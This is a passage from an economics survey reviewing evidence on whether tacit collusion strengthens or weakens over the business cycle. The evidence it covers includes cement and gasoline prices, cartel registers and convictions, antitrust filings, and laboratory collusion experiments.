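Rotemberg and Saloner divided the average price of portland cement in each year from 1947 to 1981 by an index of all producer prices, then regressed the growth of this real price on the growth of national output (GNP). They did the same with an index of construction material prices. They also ran each regression with a correction for the tendency of the unexplained part of one year's price change to carry over into the next.

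| Cement price relative to | Corrected for carryover | Change in price growth per extra point of GNP growth | Standard error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All producer prices | No | −0.44 | 0.24 | 10% |
| All producer prices | Yes | −0.46 | 0.20 | 15% |
| Construction materials | No | −0.88 | 0.16 | 48% |
| Construction materials | Yes | −0.82 | 0.15 | 52% |

According to the first row, the real price rises about 1.2 percent in a year when GNP grows 3 percent and falls about 0.6 percent in a year when GNP grows 7 percent. According to the third row, it rises 1.2 percent at the lower growth rate and falls 2.3 percent at the higher one. The real price rose in the recession years 1954 and 1958 and fell in the boom years 1955 and 1959. Scherer's account predicts the opposite, and Rotemberg and Saloner write that the result surprised them.

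Rotemberg and Saloner give two reasons for caution. First, demand for cement might follow GNP only loosely. The growth of cement output has a correlation of 0.69 with GNP growth and 0.77 with the growth of construction, which they say is not enough to settle the matter. Second, the regressions leave out variables such as capacity. If firms add plants in a boom, the new capacity could explain the lower price. They reply that firms build in response to demand, so it would be surprising if the new capacity more than offset the increase in demand.

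The regressions also leave out the cost of making cement. Kilns burn a lot of fuel, and the sample includes the oil shocks of 1973–74 and 1979–80, when fuel prices rose sharply as the economy weakened. Cement would have become more expensive in those recessions even without collusion.

Slow price changes could also produce the pattern. If cement makers revise their price lists less often than other sellers, the real price of cement will fall in a boom because other prices are rising. The difference between the two indexes fits this explanation, since it implies that construction materials became more expensive relative to other goods by about 0.44 percent for each extra point of GNP growth. Sellers of other building materials raised their prices in booms, but cement makers did not, either to avoid a price war or because they were slow to change their prices.

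Cement is also expensive to haul, so firms compete mostly within regions, and a national average can hide what happens in each. Sukharomana's doctoral thesis, *Oligopolistic pricing over the deterministic market demand cycle* (1998), therefore studies 25 regional markets from 1974 to 1989. Sukharomana argues that cement makers can foresee demand because construction projects take a long time to plan and finish, and so tests Haltiwanger and Harrington's model. The thesis estimates demand and supply together, because price and quantity affect each other, and distinguishes between periods of rising and falling demand.

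Sukharomana tested two predictions of tacit collusion. The first is that, at the same level of demand, prices are higher when demand is rising than when it is falling, and the estimated prices fit this. The second is that profits peak before demand does. Sukharomana reports an early profit peak in "some markets" and treats this as weakening the case for collusion, presumably because the other markets did not have one. Sukharomana concludes that strong support for tacit collusion needs further study.

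The profit test may be less damaging than Sukharomana thought, because colluding firms earn their highest profit early only when they can barely sustain collusion. In the four-phase cycle described earlier, two firms with a discount factor of 0.52 earn about $135 in the rising phase and $130 at the peak. With a discount factor of 0.54, they earn $150 in the rising phase and $160 at the peak.

The price test has the opposite weakness. Cement plants are expensive, and in Knittel and Lepore's model firms with expensive capacity generally charge less when demand is rising. The result in the thesis would then be evidence against collusion, unless the regional markets had ample spare capacity.

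*Oligopolistic pricing over the deterministic market demand cycle* (Rosenbaum and Sukharomana, 2001) is the journal version of this thesis. *The Business Cycle And Competition In The U.S. Brewing Industry* (Gallet and Euzent) cites it as support for the view that colluding firms compete harder when demand is high and expected profits are low. The thesis compares periods with equal demand, so it supports the claim about expected profits better than the claim about high demand.

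### Gasoline

The same comparison is cleaner in retail gasoline, where monthly data cover many cities and the wholesale price measures most of the cost. Borenstein and Shepard (1996), in *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, followed 43 cities for 72 months. They asked whether stations' margins depend on the demand and cost expected next month, holding current demand and cost fixed.

Borenstein and Shepard found that gasoline margins are larger when demand is about to rise. In their 1993 working paper, which covers 59 cities, a 10 percent increase in expected demand next month goes with a margin about 3.7 percent larger this month. A 10 percent increase in next month's expected wholesale price goes with a margin about 3.7 percent smaller. This also fits the theory, because higher costs next month reduce the profits a station would lose by starting a price war now.

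On a margin of 10 cents a gallon, either effect is worth less than half a cent, but the direction is informative because other explanations predict the opposite. If stations were mainly managing their inventories, they would hold on to gasoline when they expected the wholesale price to rise, and so charge more now. Borenstein and Shepard found that they charge less. If stations were trying to build a loyal clientele, they would have a reason to cut prices ahead of a busy season, but margins rise then.

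The demand result is stronger evidence of collusion than the wholesale-price result. Stations often pass on changes in the wholesale price with a delay, so margins widen while wholesale prices are falling, whether or not the stations are colluding. This delay does not explain why margins would widen before a busy month.

The size of the demand effect is hard to explain if stations expect cheating to set off a permanent price war. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, next month accounts for only 1 percent of what a cheating station would lose in such a war. A 10 percent rise in next month's profit alone should then raise the sustainable margin by about 0.1 percent, far less than the estimated 3.7 percent. The estimate makes more sense if stations expect a price war to last about three months, because next month would then be a third of the loss. It also makes sense if a busy month ahead usually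 means several more will follow.

These results support models in which expected profits sustain collusion. Because the comparison holds current demand fixed, the results do not show whether collusion is weaker in booms or in slumps.

### Rayon, beer, aluminum and steel

For industries without a good measure of cost, economists often estimate how competitively the firms behave along with everything else. Gallet and Euzent explain the method in their study of brewing. They write price as

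P = MC + θ × m × Q,

where MC is marginal cost, Q is the quantity sold, and m is how far the price must fall for buyers to take one more unit. The index θ is 0 if the firms price at cost and 1 if they maximize their joint profit. If buyers want 20 − p units and each costs $4 to make, the price is $4 when θ is 0, $9.33 when it is 0.5, and $12 when it is 1. The economist then lets θ depend on the state of the market and estimates which conditions raise or lower it.

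Gallet (1994), in *The effects of anticipated and unanticipated demand movements on oligopoly conduct*, applied a model of this kind to American rayon producers in the 1930s, the industry and decade that Scherer had cited. The results do not fit any one theory well. Producers had most trouble coordinating when they could expect future demand to be low and rising. In Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, this should be one of the safest times to collude, because the gain from cheating is small and better years are coming. In Fabra's version with tight capacity, collusion is weakest at this point, but rayon plants are unlikely to have been short of capacity during a depression.

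Gallet also found that coordination improved after large unexpected falls in demand, the opposite of what Green and Porter predict. In an extended version, Gallet let coordination depend on the discounted value of all expected future profits. Coordination was then weakest when producers could expect profits to fall, as the models with foresight predict. This agrees with the earlier result only if demand and profits sometimes moved in opposite directions, which can happen when costs or prices change for other reasons.

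Gallet and Euzent estimated the same sort of index for American brewers from annual data for 1964 to 1992. To measure expected profits, they forecast future revenues and costs from current and past ones. They count an unexpected fall in demand only if it is more than 1.24 times the typical error of their demand equation, because firms in Green and Porter's model do not react to small falls.

The evidence from brewers is mixed. They competed harder after large unexpected falls in demand, as Green and Porter predict, and when expected profits were low, as Rotemberg and Saloner predict. But they competed less when observed demand was high, which contradicts Rotemberg and Saloner's main claim.

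A large unexpected fall also has a tiny effect. It lowers θ by about 0.004, which in the $4 example would reduce a price of $9.33 by about 3 cents. The other two results may reflect a long-run trend instead of the business cycle. The five largest brewers' market share rose from 39 percent in 1964 to 88 percent in 1992, and the adult population, which raises demand for beer, grew too. The index does not include concentration, so with only 28 observations, brewers may seem to collude more when demand is high only because there were fewer of them by then.

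The results for aluminum and steel are less ambiguous. In *The Effects Of The Business Cycle On Oligopoly Coordination*, Rosenbaum and Yang report that prices and margins in the American aluminum industry rise with expected future demand, as Haltiwanger and Harrington's model implies. They tried several assumptions about how past conditions affect the present, which is sensible because nobody observes what aluminum producers expected, but it also gives more chances of finding a specification that fits.

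*Cyclical fluctuations and coordination in the US steel industry* (1997) finds that steelmakers' coordination was weakest when demand was high and the supply of imports was low. Both conditions leave American mills more orders to compete for, so the result fits Rotemberg and Saloner. It goes against Scherer's view of the industry.

All estimates of this kind depend on the demand curve. If the economist misjudges how buyers respond to price, the error ends up in the estimate of the firms' behavior. Rapson's work on the 1955 carmakers showed how much this can matter.

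### A panel of manufacturing industries

Studies of single industries raise the question of how economists chose them. Ian Domowitz, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen avoided this problem in *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* by using data on 312 American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1981. They picked the 57 that best matched the assumptions of the collusion models. These were long-established industries in which four firms made more than half the sales and most of the output went to other businesses. Domowitz and colleagues treated the 39 with margins above the average for such producer goods as the most likely to be colluding.

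Domowitz and colleagues first compared the margins of the 39 industries with what theory predicts. If a monopolist faces buyers whose demand falls by ε percent when the price rises by 1 percent, its margin is 1/ε. If firms compete by choosing quantities, their average margin is H/ε, where H is the sum of the squared market shares and rarely exceeds 0.35. With ε at 1.5 and H at 0.3, the two margins are 67 percent and 20 percent. The 39 industries averaged 33 percent, compared with 25 percent for all producer-goods industries. Domowitz and colleagues conclude that the margins look more like competition than monopoly, but they note that the answer depends on ε. If ε were 3, a monopolist's margin would also be 33 percent.

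Next they looked for price wars. With ε at 2 and H at 0.3, a change from monopoly pricing to quantity competition should cut the price by about 40 percent. Prices rose more slowly than the manufacturing average in 15 of the 39 industries in the recession year 1970 and in 10 in the recession year 1975, but the gaps were small. Over the whole period, only corn milling and X-ray equipment had prices that fell by more than 20 percent in a year relative to that average.

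Annual national data could easily miss a price war. The six-week bromine war of 1902, for example, would have lowered that year's average price by only about 5 percent. Domowitz and colleagues answer that such a short war would be too mild to deter cheating, but the bromine cartel did fight one. National data could also miss a war confined to one region, which matters for an industry like cement. The panel is therefore better evidence against long, industry-wide price wars than against short or regional ones.

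Domowitz and colleagues also estimated how prices and costs respond to the share of manufacturing capacity in use, their measure of the business cycle. The table shows the effect of a 10-point increase in that share on yearly growth rates, in percentage points. The last two columns combine their two estimates.

| Industries | Price, holding cost fixed | Cost per unit | Price, allowing for cost | Price minus cost |
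|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not concentrated | +0.2 | −2.2 | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| Concentrated, low margin | +1.2 | −4.0 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Concentrated, high margin | −1.3 | −6.4 | −4.8 | +1.6 |

The result that favors Rotemberg and Saloner is in the first column. Holding cost fixed, prices in the high-margin industries fall in a boom, while prices in the other two groups rise slightly, by amounts that may be due to chance. Domowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is small.

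But most of the fall in high-margin prices in a boom follows a larger fall in recorded cost, so the gap between price and recorded cost widens for all three groups. Prices can therefore be countercyclical while margins are procyclical. Which of the two bears on collusion depends on whether recorded cost is a good measure of marginal cost.

### The trouble with marginal cost

Models of collusion concern the cost of making one more unit, but government statistics record total spending on payroll and materials. Some of the payroll goes to people the firm would employ anyway, and spreading their pay over more units in a boom makes each unit look cheaper to produce.

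Rotemberg and Saloner argue that recorded margins can rise in a boom even though firms are competing harder, because some costs do not rise with output. Suppose a firm sells 50 units in a normal year at $10 each. Each extra unit costs it $6, and it also pays $100 in fixed salaries. Its true margin, which counts only the cost of an extra unit, is 40 percent, while its recorded margin, which also counts salaries, is 20 percent. In a boom it cuts its price to $9.50 and sells 100 units. Its true margin falls to 37 percent, but its recorded margin rises to 26 percent.

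Domowitz and colleagues say that they removed any fixed cost by using changes in cost instead of levels. This seems insufficient, because fixed salaries per unit fall when output rises and so still affect changes in unit cost.

Marginal cost differs from recorded cost in two other ways that would make true margins more countercyclical than recorded ones. In a boom, firms pay overtime and use older machines, so an extra unit costs more than the average one. In a slump, a firm that keeps idle workers on its payroll can make an extra unit for little more than the cost of materials.

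Rotemberg and Saloner tried to get around the problem by comparing prices with wages. They used the economist Michael Burda's correlations between employment and the real product wage in 20 broad industries from 1947 to 1978. The real product wage is the hourly wage divided by the price of what the industry adds to its materials. A positive correlation means that the price tends to fall relative to the wage when employment is high, which suggests that firms cut their margins in booms.

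The correlation was positive in seven of the ten more concentrated industries but in only three of the ten less concentrated ones. A difference this large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time, or about 4 percent without three industries whose correlations are close to zero. The four most concentrated industries do not follow the pattern, however. Vehicles and rubber have positive correlations, while tobacco and paper have strongly negative ones. Rotemberg and Saloner describe their dividing line between the two groups as somewhat arbitrary.

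They also quote Scherer's summary of earlier studies, which found that firms in concentrated industries raise their margins less in booms and cut them less in slumps. Domowitz and colleagues had found the reverse in their own earlier work, where margins moved more with the cycle in concentrated industries. Researchers therefore disagree even about how recorded margins behave, before any correction for marginal cost.

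### Countercyclical prices without collusion

Even if true margins fall in booms, firms might cut them for reasons that do not depend on rivals' threats. Judith Chevalier, Anil Kashyap and Peter Rossi reported in 2003 that retailers discount goods when seasonal demand for them peaks. Stores have a motive to do this because shoppers choose where to go partly by advertised prices, and a discount attracts the most people when it is on something many of them want that week.

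If stores collude, their margins should be narrowest when total shopping is heaviest, such as in December, because a store then gains most by undercutting its rivals on everything. A discount on barbecue supplies in July, when the store's total sales are ordinary, is probably a way to draw customers in.

Firms may also hold prices down to protect their reputation. In Bagwell's *Countercyclical Pricing in Customer Markets* (2004), buyers know what firms charged in the past but not what they charge today, so they keep buying from firms with a record of low prices. A firm that raises its price to the monopoly level earns more from its customers once and then loses them.

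The business cycle affects this choice in the opposite way from how it affects collusion. When demand is growing and likely to keep growing, a firm's reputation is worth more, so the firm will accept a lower price now to keep it. Bagwell finds that prices are then countercyclical in the equilibrium buyers like best.

In the two-firm market used earlier to illustrate Bagwell and Staiger's model, colluding firms could charge $10 while the market was growing and $6.14 while it was shrinking, when growth and decline each had an 80 percent chance of continuing.

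Now suppose that reputation limits the price. For every $100 that a firm could earn today at the monopoly price, its expected later profits are worth about $58 in a growing market and $46 in a shrinking one. It will resist raising its price only if it earns at least the difference today, which is $42 in the growing market and $54 in the shrinking one. The lowest prices at which it earns that much are about $2.37 and $3.24, respectively.

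Bagwell concludes that if growth tends to persist, as estimates for American GNP suggest, customer markets are a more likely source of countercyclical margins than collusion is. Countercyclical prices are therefore weaker evidence for Rotemberg and Saloner's model, which predicts them when shocks are independent. When growth persists, the collusion model predicts procyclical prices.

Entry by new firms can also change prices over the cycle, even without collusion. Spiegel and Stahl (2014), in *Industry Structure and Pricing Over the Business Cycle*, model an established firm facing one potential entrant. In their model, entry, prices and margins all rise with demand, although the average market price can fall in a boom if the entrant moves first.

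Slow price adjustment is another possibility, and the manufacturing panel provides some evidence for it. In the high-margin industries, about 31 percent of one year's price change carried over into the next, compared with 11 to 14 percent in the other two groups. Domowitz and colleagues suggest that this stickiness may matter more than the different responses to the cycle.

### Margins in the economy as a whole

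Economists who study the whole economy have the same difficulty with marginal cost, and their estimates conflict. *Endogenous Firm Competition and the Cyclicality of Markups* (Afrouzi 2016), a draft of the 2018 paper on expected output growth, cites a 2012 study by Mark Bils and colleagues that found countercyclical markups and a 2013 study by Christopher Nekarda and Valerie Ramey that found the opposite.

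Nekarda and Ramey also find that high markups tend to come before high output and low markups after it. Collusion models with foresight predict roughly this pattern, since firms that expect growth can sustain a higher price than firms that expect a decline. Afrouzi shows that a model of tacit collusion reproduces the pattern closely if output keeps rising for a while after a shock, but not if output jumps at once and then declines.

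Afrouzi also tested collusion against the customer explanation. In both kinds of model, a firm's markup depends on how much it expects output to grow. Colluding firms charge more when they expect growth, while firms building up a clientele charge less, because each customer they win now will buy more later.

The test needs data on what firms expect, which price statistics do not contain. Afrouzi used a survey of firms in New Zealand and found their behavior most consistent with tacit collusion. This evidence comes from one survey in one country, and a test between two theories cannot rule out a third, such as slow price adjustment. But the result agrees with the gasoline study, in which margins also rose when firms could expect more demand.

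## When cartels form and when they end

Economists who study prices and margins have to infer collusion, usually from an uncertain estimate of cost. Others date cartels using documents, such as contracts, government registers and the decisions of courts and competition authorities. They can then ask whether cartels start or end more often in good years than in bad ones.

### Cartels that did not have to hide

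Between the world wars, many international cartels were legal and put their agreements in writing. *Cartel contract duration* (Suslow 2005) covers 71 cartel episodes in 45 industries between 1920 and 1939. They lasted 8.3 years on average, but 43 were still running when the Second World War began, so it is unknown how long those would otherwise have lasted. The 28 that ended earlier lasted 3.7 years on average.

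Suslow found that cartels ended sooner when their environment was more uncertain, and that other features of the industry and the cartel mattered much less. A later study of modern cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), adds that volatility shortened the interwar cartels' lives whether the economy was moving up or down. Bernhardt and Rastad cite Suslow's article as evidence that collusion is harder in downturns, but the result applies to upturns too.

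Levenstein and Suslow also describe two earlier studies that disagree about whether cartels fail in booms or slumps. Andrew Dick found that legal American export cartels between 1918 and 1965 were more likely to fail in downturns that firms could anticipate, while unexpected changes in the economy made no significant difference. This fits Haltiwanger and Harrington's model better than Green and Porter's. Jaime Marquez, using a sample of international cartels from 1888 to 1984, found that rapid growth in demand made cartels less stable. But growth also attracts new producers, which can cause a cartel to fail even if no member is tempted to cheat.

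There is less evidence about when legal cartels formed. The economist John Connor writes that firms sometimes announced a new cartel in the business press after a disastrous fall in prices, which would suggest that cartels formed in slumps. But many lawyers and scholars at the time thought cartels were useful in hard times, so firms had a reason to mention the fall in prices in their announcements.

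### Finland's register

Finland provides a better test. Cartels were legal there until the early 1990s, and a government office set up under a 1958 law kept a register of them. Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018), in *Cartels Uncovered*, used the register to follow 193 manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990 and found at least one nationwide cartel in 134 of them.

These cartels resemble the ones in the theory because they mostly had to police themselves. *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018), a companion study of 898 registered cartels, reports that former officials of the competition authority could recall only one court case over a cartel contract. It also found that the kind of agreement firms chose, such as fixing prices or dividing up the market, depended on demand at the time and in the near future.

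In about 81 percent of cases, the register does not show whether an industry had a cartel in a given year. The table starts from years in which the state was known and shows how often each state followed in the next year.

| Records for one year | No cartel the next year | Cartel the next year | Unknown the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cartel | 59.5% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Cartel | 11.2% | 63.2% | 25.6% |

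Counting the known changes would be misleading if officials heard about new cartels more often than about ones that had ended. Hyytinen and colleagues therefore estimate four probabilities together. Two are the chance that an industry without a cartel forms one and the chance that an existing cartel survives another year. The other two are the chances that the records show an industry's true state when it has a cartel and when it does not.

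The four shares in the table's first two columns of figures determine the four probabilities if these are the same in every industry and year. On that assumption, an industry without a cartel has about a 26 percent chance of forming one within a year, and an existing cartel has about an 86 percent chance of surviving the year, which implies an average life of about seven years. These figures are rough because the records are fullest for industries that dealt with the register. Hyytinen and colleagues let the probabilities vary with the economy, the industry and the register's activity, and estimate that nearly all of Finnish manufacturing had cartels by the end of the 1980s, because cartels seldom ended and industries became more likely to form them.

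Hyytinen and colleagues study the business cycle by splitting Finnish GDP into a long-run trend and positive and negative shocks around it. According to Khan and Strathearn, the study found that cartels were more likely to form and to survive when there were positive shocks. This goes against Rotemberg and Saloner's model. But GDP is an imperfect guide to demand in any one of the 193 industries, and a cartel that survives a boom may still have had to cut its price.

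### OPEC's production wars

OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, also operates openly. Its members limit output instead of fixing a price, so its price wars occur when members pump more than they agreed and the price falls. Bernhardt and Rastad write that the two largest, in 1986 and 1997, came when demand was extremely low. They cite this as evidence that even commodity cartels find it difficult to collude in downturns, a pattern explained by their model, in which members need cash.

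Two episodes are weak evidence about timing. A production war also lowers the price, so a low oil price alone does not show that demand was weak beforehand. OPEC outlived both wars, so neither was a full breakdown. Levenstein and Suslow leave state-run cartels out of their sample because those cartels have goals beyond profit.

### International cartels caught since 1990

Levenstein and Suslow study 81 private international cartels, all convicted by the United States or the European Union after 1990. Most sold chemicals or other goods to manufacturers. The oldest began in 1971 and the last ended in 2007. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and the median was seven.

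The study estimates the risk that a cartel still running at the start of a year will end during that year, and how much each circumstance changes that risk. It separates cartels that authorities broke up from those whose members chose to end them, and the second kind of ending is called "natural death". About 5 percent of the cartels died naturally in an average year.

Levenstein and Suslow tried four measures of the business cycle and concluded that none had a significant effect on natural death, but their estimates are less clear. A cartel was about 2.2 times as likely to die naturally in a year with a US recession, although a difference this large would arise by chance about 13 percent of the time. The risk also rose when world GDP was above its trend. They mark this effect as statistically significant in their table of results but say in the text that it is not.

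The size of the GDP effect is hard to judge because the published ratio, 1.00, is rounded and is for a single extra billion dollars of world GDP. GDP typically differed from its trend by about $156 billion, so an ordinary boom could do anything from barely changing the risk to doubling it.

The recession and GDP estimates do not necessarily conflict, because a recession often begins while output is still high. Haltiwanger and Harrington also expect collusion to be weakest at that point. But the estimates rely on only 29 natural deaths, too few to settle the question. Levenstein and Suslow note that the economic shocks in the period they studied were much smaller than those before the Second World War, which could explain why Suslow and Dick found larger effects.

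The financial health of the members had a clearer effect. If at least one member's income did not cover its interest payments, the cartel was 3.4 times as likely to die naturally. A 5 percent chance of ending in a given year would become about 17 percent. This supports the argument that firms in need of cash make unreliable partners, and such firms are more common in slumps. However, only about 4 percent of the observations, or roughly 20 cartel-years, involved a cartel with a member in this position.

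The interest rate on short-term US government debt had no detectable effect, which seems to count against Dal Bó's theory that collusion weakens when interest rates rise. But Khan and Strathearn cite a 2016 study by Levenstein and Suslow, which found that American cartels ended sooner when real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates were higher. That result is more informative because a real rate better measures how much a firm gives up by waiting.

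### Why cartels end

Levenstein and Suslow recorded the main event that ended each cartel:

| What ended the cartel | Cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities acting on other information, including whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member's application for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Evidence from an investigation of another cartel | 13 | 8.8 |
| Growth of producers outside the cartel | 7 | 6.4 |
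| A customer's complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Only six cartels ended mainly because of cheating, though many of the others continued for years despite some cheating. A third of the cartels agreed in advance how a member that sold too much would compensate the others, usually by buying some of their output. These cartels had about one-seventh the risk of natural death of those without such an agreement. Cartels that punished members for breaking the agreement had about four times the risk of those that didn't, perhaps because unstable cartels have more violations to punish.

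Many cartels ended in disputes over how to share the profits. In February 2005, members of a European wax cartel met in Hamburg and failed to agree on prices. One of them, Shell, applied for leniency in March. A member of a laminated-tube cartel applied for amnesty because it wanted to sell in the United States, which the cartel's agreement did not allow. In the bromine cartel, a new low-cost producer, Dow, sold at low prices for several years. According to Levenstein, its rivals were reluctant to believe its costs were so low until the price war convinced them.

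Authorities may also get credit for ending a cartel that was already failing. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, under indictment for fixing vitamin prices, told investigators about its cartel in methionine, a feed additive, but not about its cartel in methylglucamine. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices because a large rival, Monsanto, had refused to join, while the two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market.

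### The vitamin cartels

The vitamin cartels of the 1990s show how much outside producers can matter. The Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche led several of them, each covering a different vitamin, and the members monitored one another closely. In the vitamin B2 cartel, Roche could track its Japanese partner, Takeda, through official export figures because Takeda was the only member producing in Japan. In the vitamin A cartel, a member that had sold much more than its share by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others.

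These arrangements could not control firms outside the cartels. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993. Roche later told the European Commission that by the first half of 1994 the members recognized that their agreement was no longer viable and decided to end it. Levenstein and Suslow attribute the end of the B1 and B2 cartels mainly to Chinese exports too, though cheating also weakened the B2 cartel.

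Losing sales to outsiders affected the cartel's members much like a foreseeable fall in demand, even if buyers wanted as much of the vitamin as before. A cartel can therefore face a slump in its own market while the wider economy is growing, which a study comparing break-ups with GDP would miss.

### Which cartels come to light

Records of convicted cartels leave out the cartels that authorities never caught. Suppose half of all cartels would last two years and half would last ten, and that authorities have a 10 percent chance of catching a running cartel in each year. They would catch 19 percent of the short-lived cartels and 65 percent of the long-lived ones, so about three-quarters of convicted cartels would be of the long-lived type. But being caught also cuts a cartel short, so convicted cartels would have lasted 3.9 years on average, while all cartels would average six years if left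 alone. The average life of convicted cartels can therefore be higher or lower than the average life of all cartels without convictions.

Stricter enforcement also changes which cartels are in the sample. Levenstein and Suslow cite a model by Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang in which tougher enforcement makes the least stable cartels collapse at once, so the cartels caught soon afterwards are older on average. Levenstein and Suslow's data fit this prediction, since the cartels that ended after 1998 had lasted longer than those that ended between 1995 and 1998.

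This makes it harder to study the effect of the business cycle, because enforcement became much stricter during the long American boom of the 1990s. From 1993, the US government offered automatic amnesty to the first cartel member to confess, and in 1995 it broke up a cartel in lysine, another feed additive, with the help of an executive at one of the member firms. Levenstein and Suslow estimate that the risk of a cartel ending, whether by prosecution or naturally, was more than four times as high after 1995 as before. Researchers who ignored the change in policy could easily conclude that the boom had broken up the cartels.

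### Antitrust filings over the business cycle

Khan and Strathearn count the cases that the US Department of Justice files. Their model implies that more cartels operate when demand is rising, so filings should rise too if the chance of an investigation stays the same.

They tested this on quarterly data for 1970 to 2016, comparing the number of collusion cases with the ratio of after-tax corporate profits to GDP. They allowed for the antitrust division's budget and the 1993 amnesty program. They report that a 1 percent increase in the ratio leads to 6 percent more filings, but the increase is one percentage point, for example from 7 to 8 percent of GDP, which is a much larger change. Since there were about 6.4 collusion filings per quarter, the effect is one or two extra cases a year. The margin of error for the 6 percent estimate runs from about zero to 13 percent.

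The result also depends heavily on whether the estimate allows for the amnesty program. Collusion filings averaged 2.8 per quarter before 1993 and 9.9 afterwards. The estimated effect of profits is 6 percent with an allowance for this jump and 17 percent without it. When Khan and Strathearn use official dates of expansions and recessions instead of profits, they find 46 percent more filings in expansions without the allowance and 8 percent more with it. The 8 percent difference could easily be due to chance. This is weaker support than they suggest when they call the finding robust to different measures of the cycle.

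Even a reliable link between filings and expansions would not show that firms collude more in expansions, because a filing is dated when prosecutors bring the case, not when the firms were colluding. The average cartel in Levenstein and Suslow's sample lasted eight years, while the average American business cycle in Khan and Strathearn's calculations lasts 4.75 years. A cartel that prosecutors charge in a boom may therefore have formed in the previous boom or in the recession between the two.

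Filings also depend on how authorities find out about cartels. The budget measures how much the antitrust division can spend, but not how many firms confess or how many cases one investigation produces. Collusion cases were 33 percent more frequent in expansions than in recessions, while merger cases, which come from the same division, were only about 12 percent more frequent. This difference gives some support to Khan and Strathearn's interpretation, but mergers do not come to light through confessions, so they are an imperfect comparison.

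A rise in amnesty filings during expansions could instead mean that more cartels are failing then, if firms apply when a cartel is no longer worth keeping, as Rhône-Poulenc seems to have done with methionine. Khan and Strathearn cite a 2017 study of European cartels by Carmen García Galindo and colleagues, who found that both formation and break-up were more common in expansions. The rise in formation agrees with the Finnish evidence, while the rise in break-ups is closer to what Rotemberg and Saloner would predict. However, cartels are illegal in the European Union, so economists can date only the ones that have come to light, and some break-ups may reflect the timing of investigations.

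Khan and Strathearn recommend that authorities spend more on investigations during expansions because they expect more cartels to be operating then. If filings instead rise because cartels are breaking up, much of the extra money would go toward prosecuting cartels that were ending anyway.

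## Laboratory and simulated markets

Court records and price series rarely show what firms knew about demand or how patient they were. In laboratory experiments, volunteers act as firms for real money, and the experimenter controls how demand changes, what the players see of it and how likely another round is. The chance of another round represents the firms' patience, or discount factor, so a 25 percent chance that the computer ends the game after each round corresponds to a factor of 0.75.

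Theory allows many collusive outcomes, and experiments can also show which ones people reach. Joseph Harrington, co-author of the model with a foreseeable demand cycle, made this point in conference slides on one of the experiments, *Christian Rojas' "The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion"* (2008), writing that "experiments can pick up where theory ends". According to Engel's *Tacit Collusion* (2015), economists have run experiments on collusion for more than 50 years, but competition authorities have largely neglected them.

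### Cheating in a boom

The most direct laboratory test of Rotemberg and Saloner's model is Rojas's *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a 2008 draft of an article published in 2012. Rojas paired each of 288 University of Massachusetts students with an anonymous partner for a single game of 33 rounds. In each round, each player chose a low or a high output. If both chose low, they split the collusive profit. If only one chose high, that player earned more and the other earned less. If both chose high, they earned what competing firms would. Before the first round, each player could send the other one message from a fixed list, which made it easier to start colluding.

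Demand had a 60 percent chance of being medium and a 20 percent chance each of being high or low, regardless of what had happened before. In the version closest to Rotemberg and Saloner's model, players knew the state of demand before choosing and could work out afterwards what their partner had done. Half of these players faced one set of payoffs and half another. The table shows the payoffs converted into US dollars.

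| Demand | Gain from cheating, first payoffs | Rounds with both colluding | Gain from cheating, second payoffs | Rounds with both colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $1.70 | 42% | $1.20 | 65% |
| Medium | $0.50 | 52% | $0.35 | 70% |
| Low | $0.14 | 58% | $0.10 | 76% |

Rojas chose the first payoffs so that collusion would fail only in a boom. A permanent price war would cost each player about 53 cents per round on average. After each round there is a 75 percent chance of another, so a player can expect three more rounds, and the war would cost $1.60 in total. That is less than the $1.70 gain from cheating in a boom but more than the gain in other rounds. Under the second payoffs, a permanent war would cost $2.19, and cheating should never pay.

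As the table shows, players colluded least in booms under the first payoffs, and cooperation recovered right after each boom. But they also colluded less as demand rose under the second payoffs, where theory predicts no such decline. The gap between low and high demand is 16 points under the first payoffs and 10 under the second. Much of the decline therefore seems to be a response to the immediate gain from cheating, whether or not that gain outweighed the later losses. In Rojas's tests, the difference between booms and other rounds was clear under the first payoffs but weak under the second. The tests appear to count every player's choice in every round as a separate observation, though only 24 pairs played under each set of payoffs, so the differences are less certain than the tests suggest.

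The first payoffs also gave players less reason to cheat in a boom than Rojas intended. The computer could end the game only after round 30. Five of the six booms came by round 25, when a player could still expect about eight more rounds. Even if the pair expected to compete in every later boom, a permanent price war from round 25 would have cost a player about $2.10, more than the $1.70 gained by cheating. Rojas also gives the chance of another round after the thirtieth as 75 percent in one place and 80 percent in another, and cheating in a boom pays only if that chance is below about 76 percent.

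Players who expected a short punishment had a reason to cheat, because a three-round price war would cost them only $1.60. The quick recovery after booms suggests that many players were forgiving. Rojas tested which simple rule best explained each player's choices. The best single rule was to compete forever once either player had competed, and the second best was to compete in booms and collude otherwise. Combining the boom rule with copying the partner's last choice explained the choices better than any single rule.

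The boom rule is a less accurate description of what each pair did. It matches 54 percent of the outcomes under the first payoffs, compared with 51 percent for a rule that both players always collude. In booms, when Rotemberg and Saloner would expect both players to compete, both competed 42 percent of the time and both colluded equally often.

### What the players could see

Rojas ran two other versions of the game, each with both sets of payoffs. In one, players learned the state of demand only after they had chosen. Under the first payoffs, they colluded in 59 percent of all rounds, up from 51 percent when they knew demand in advance. Players who cannot see a boom coming cannot wait for one to cheat. Their average gain from cheating is about 67 cents, well below the $1.60 they would lose in a permanent war. Under the second payoffs, where seeing a boom should not matter, the rate was 71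 percent whether or not players knew demand in advance.

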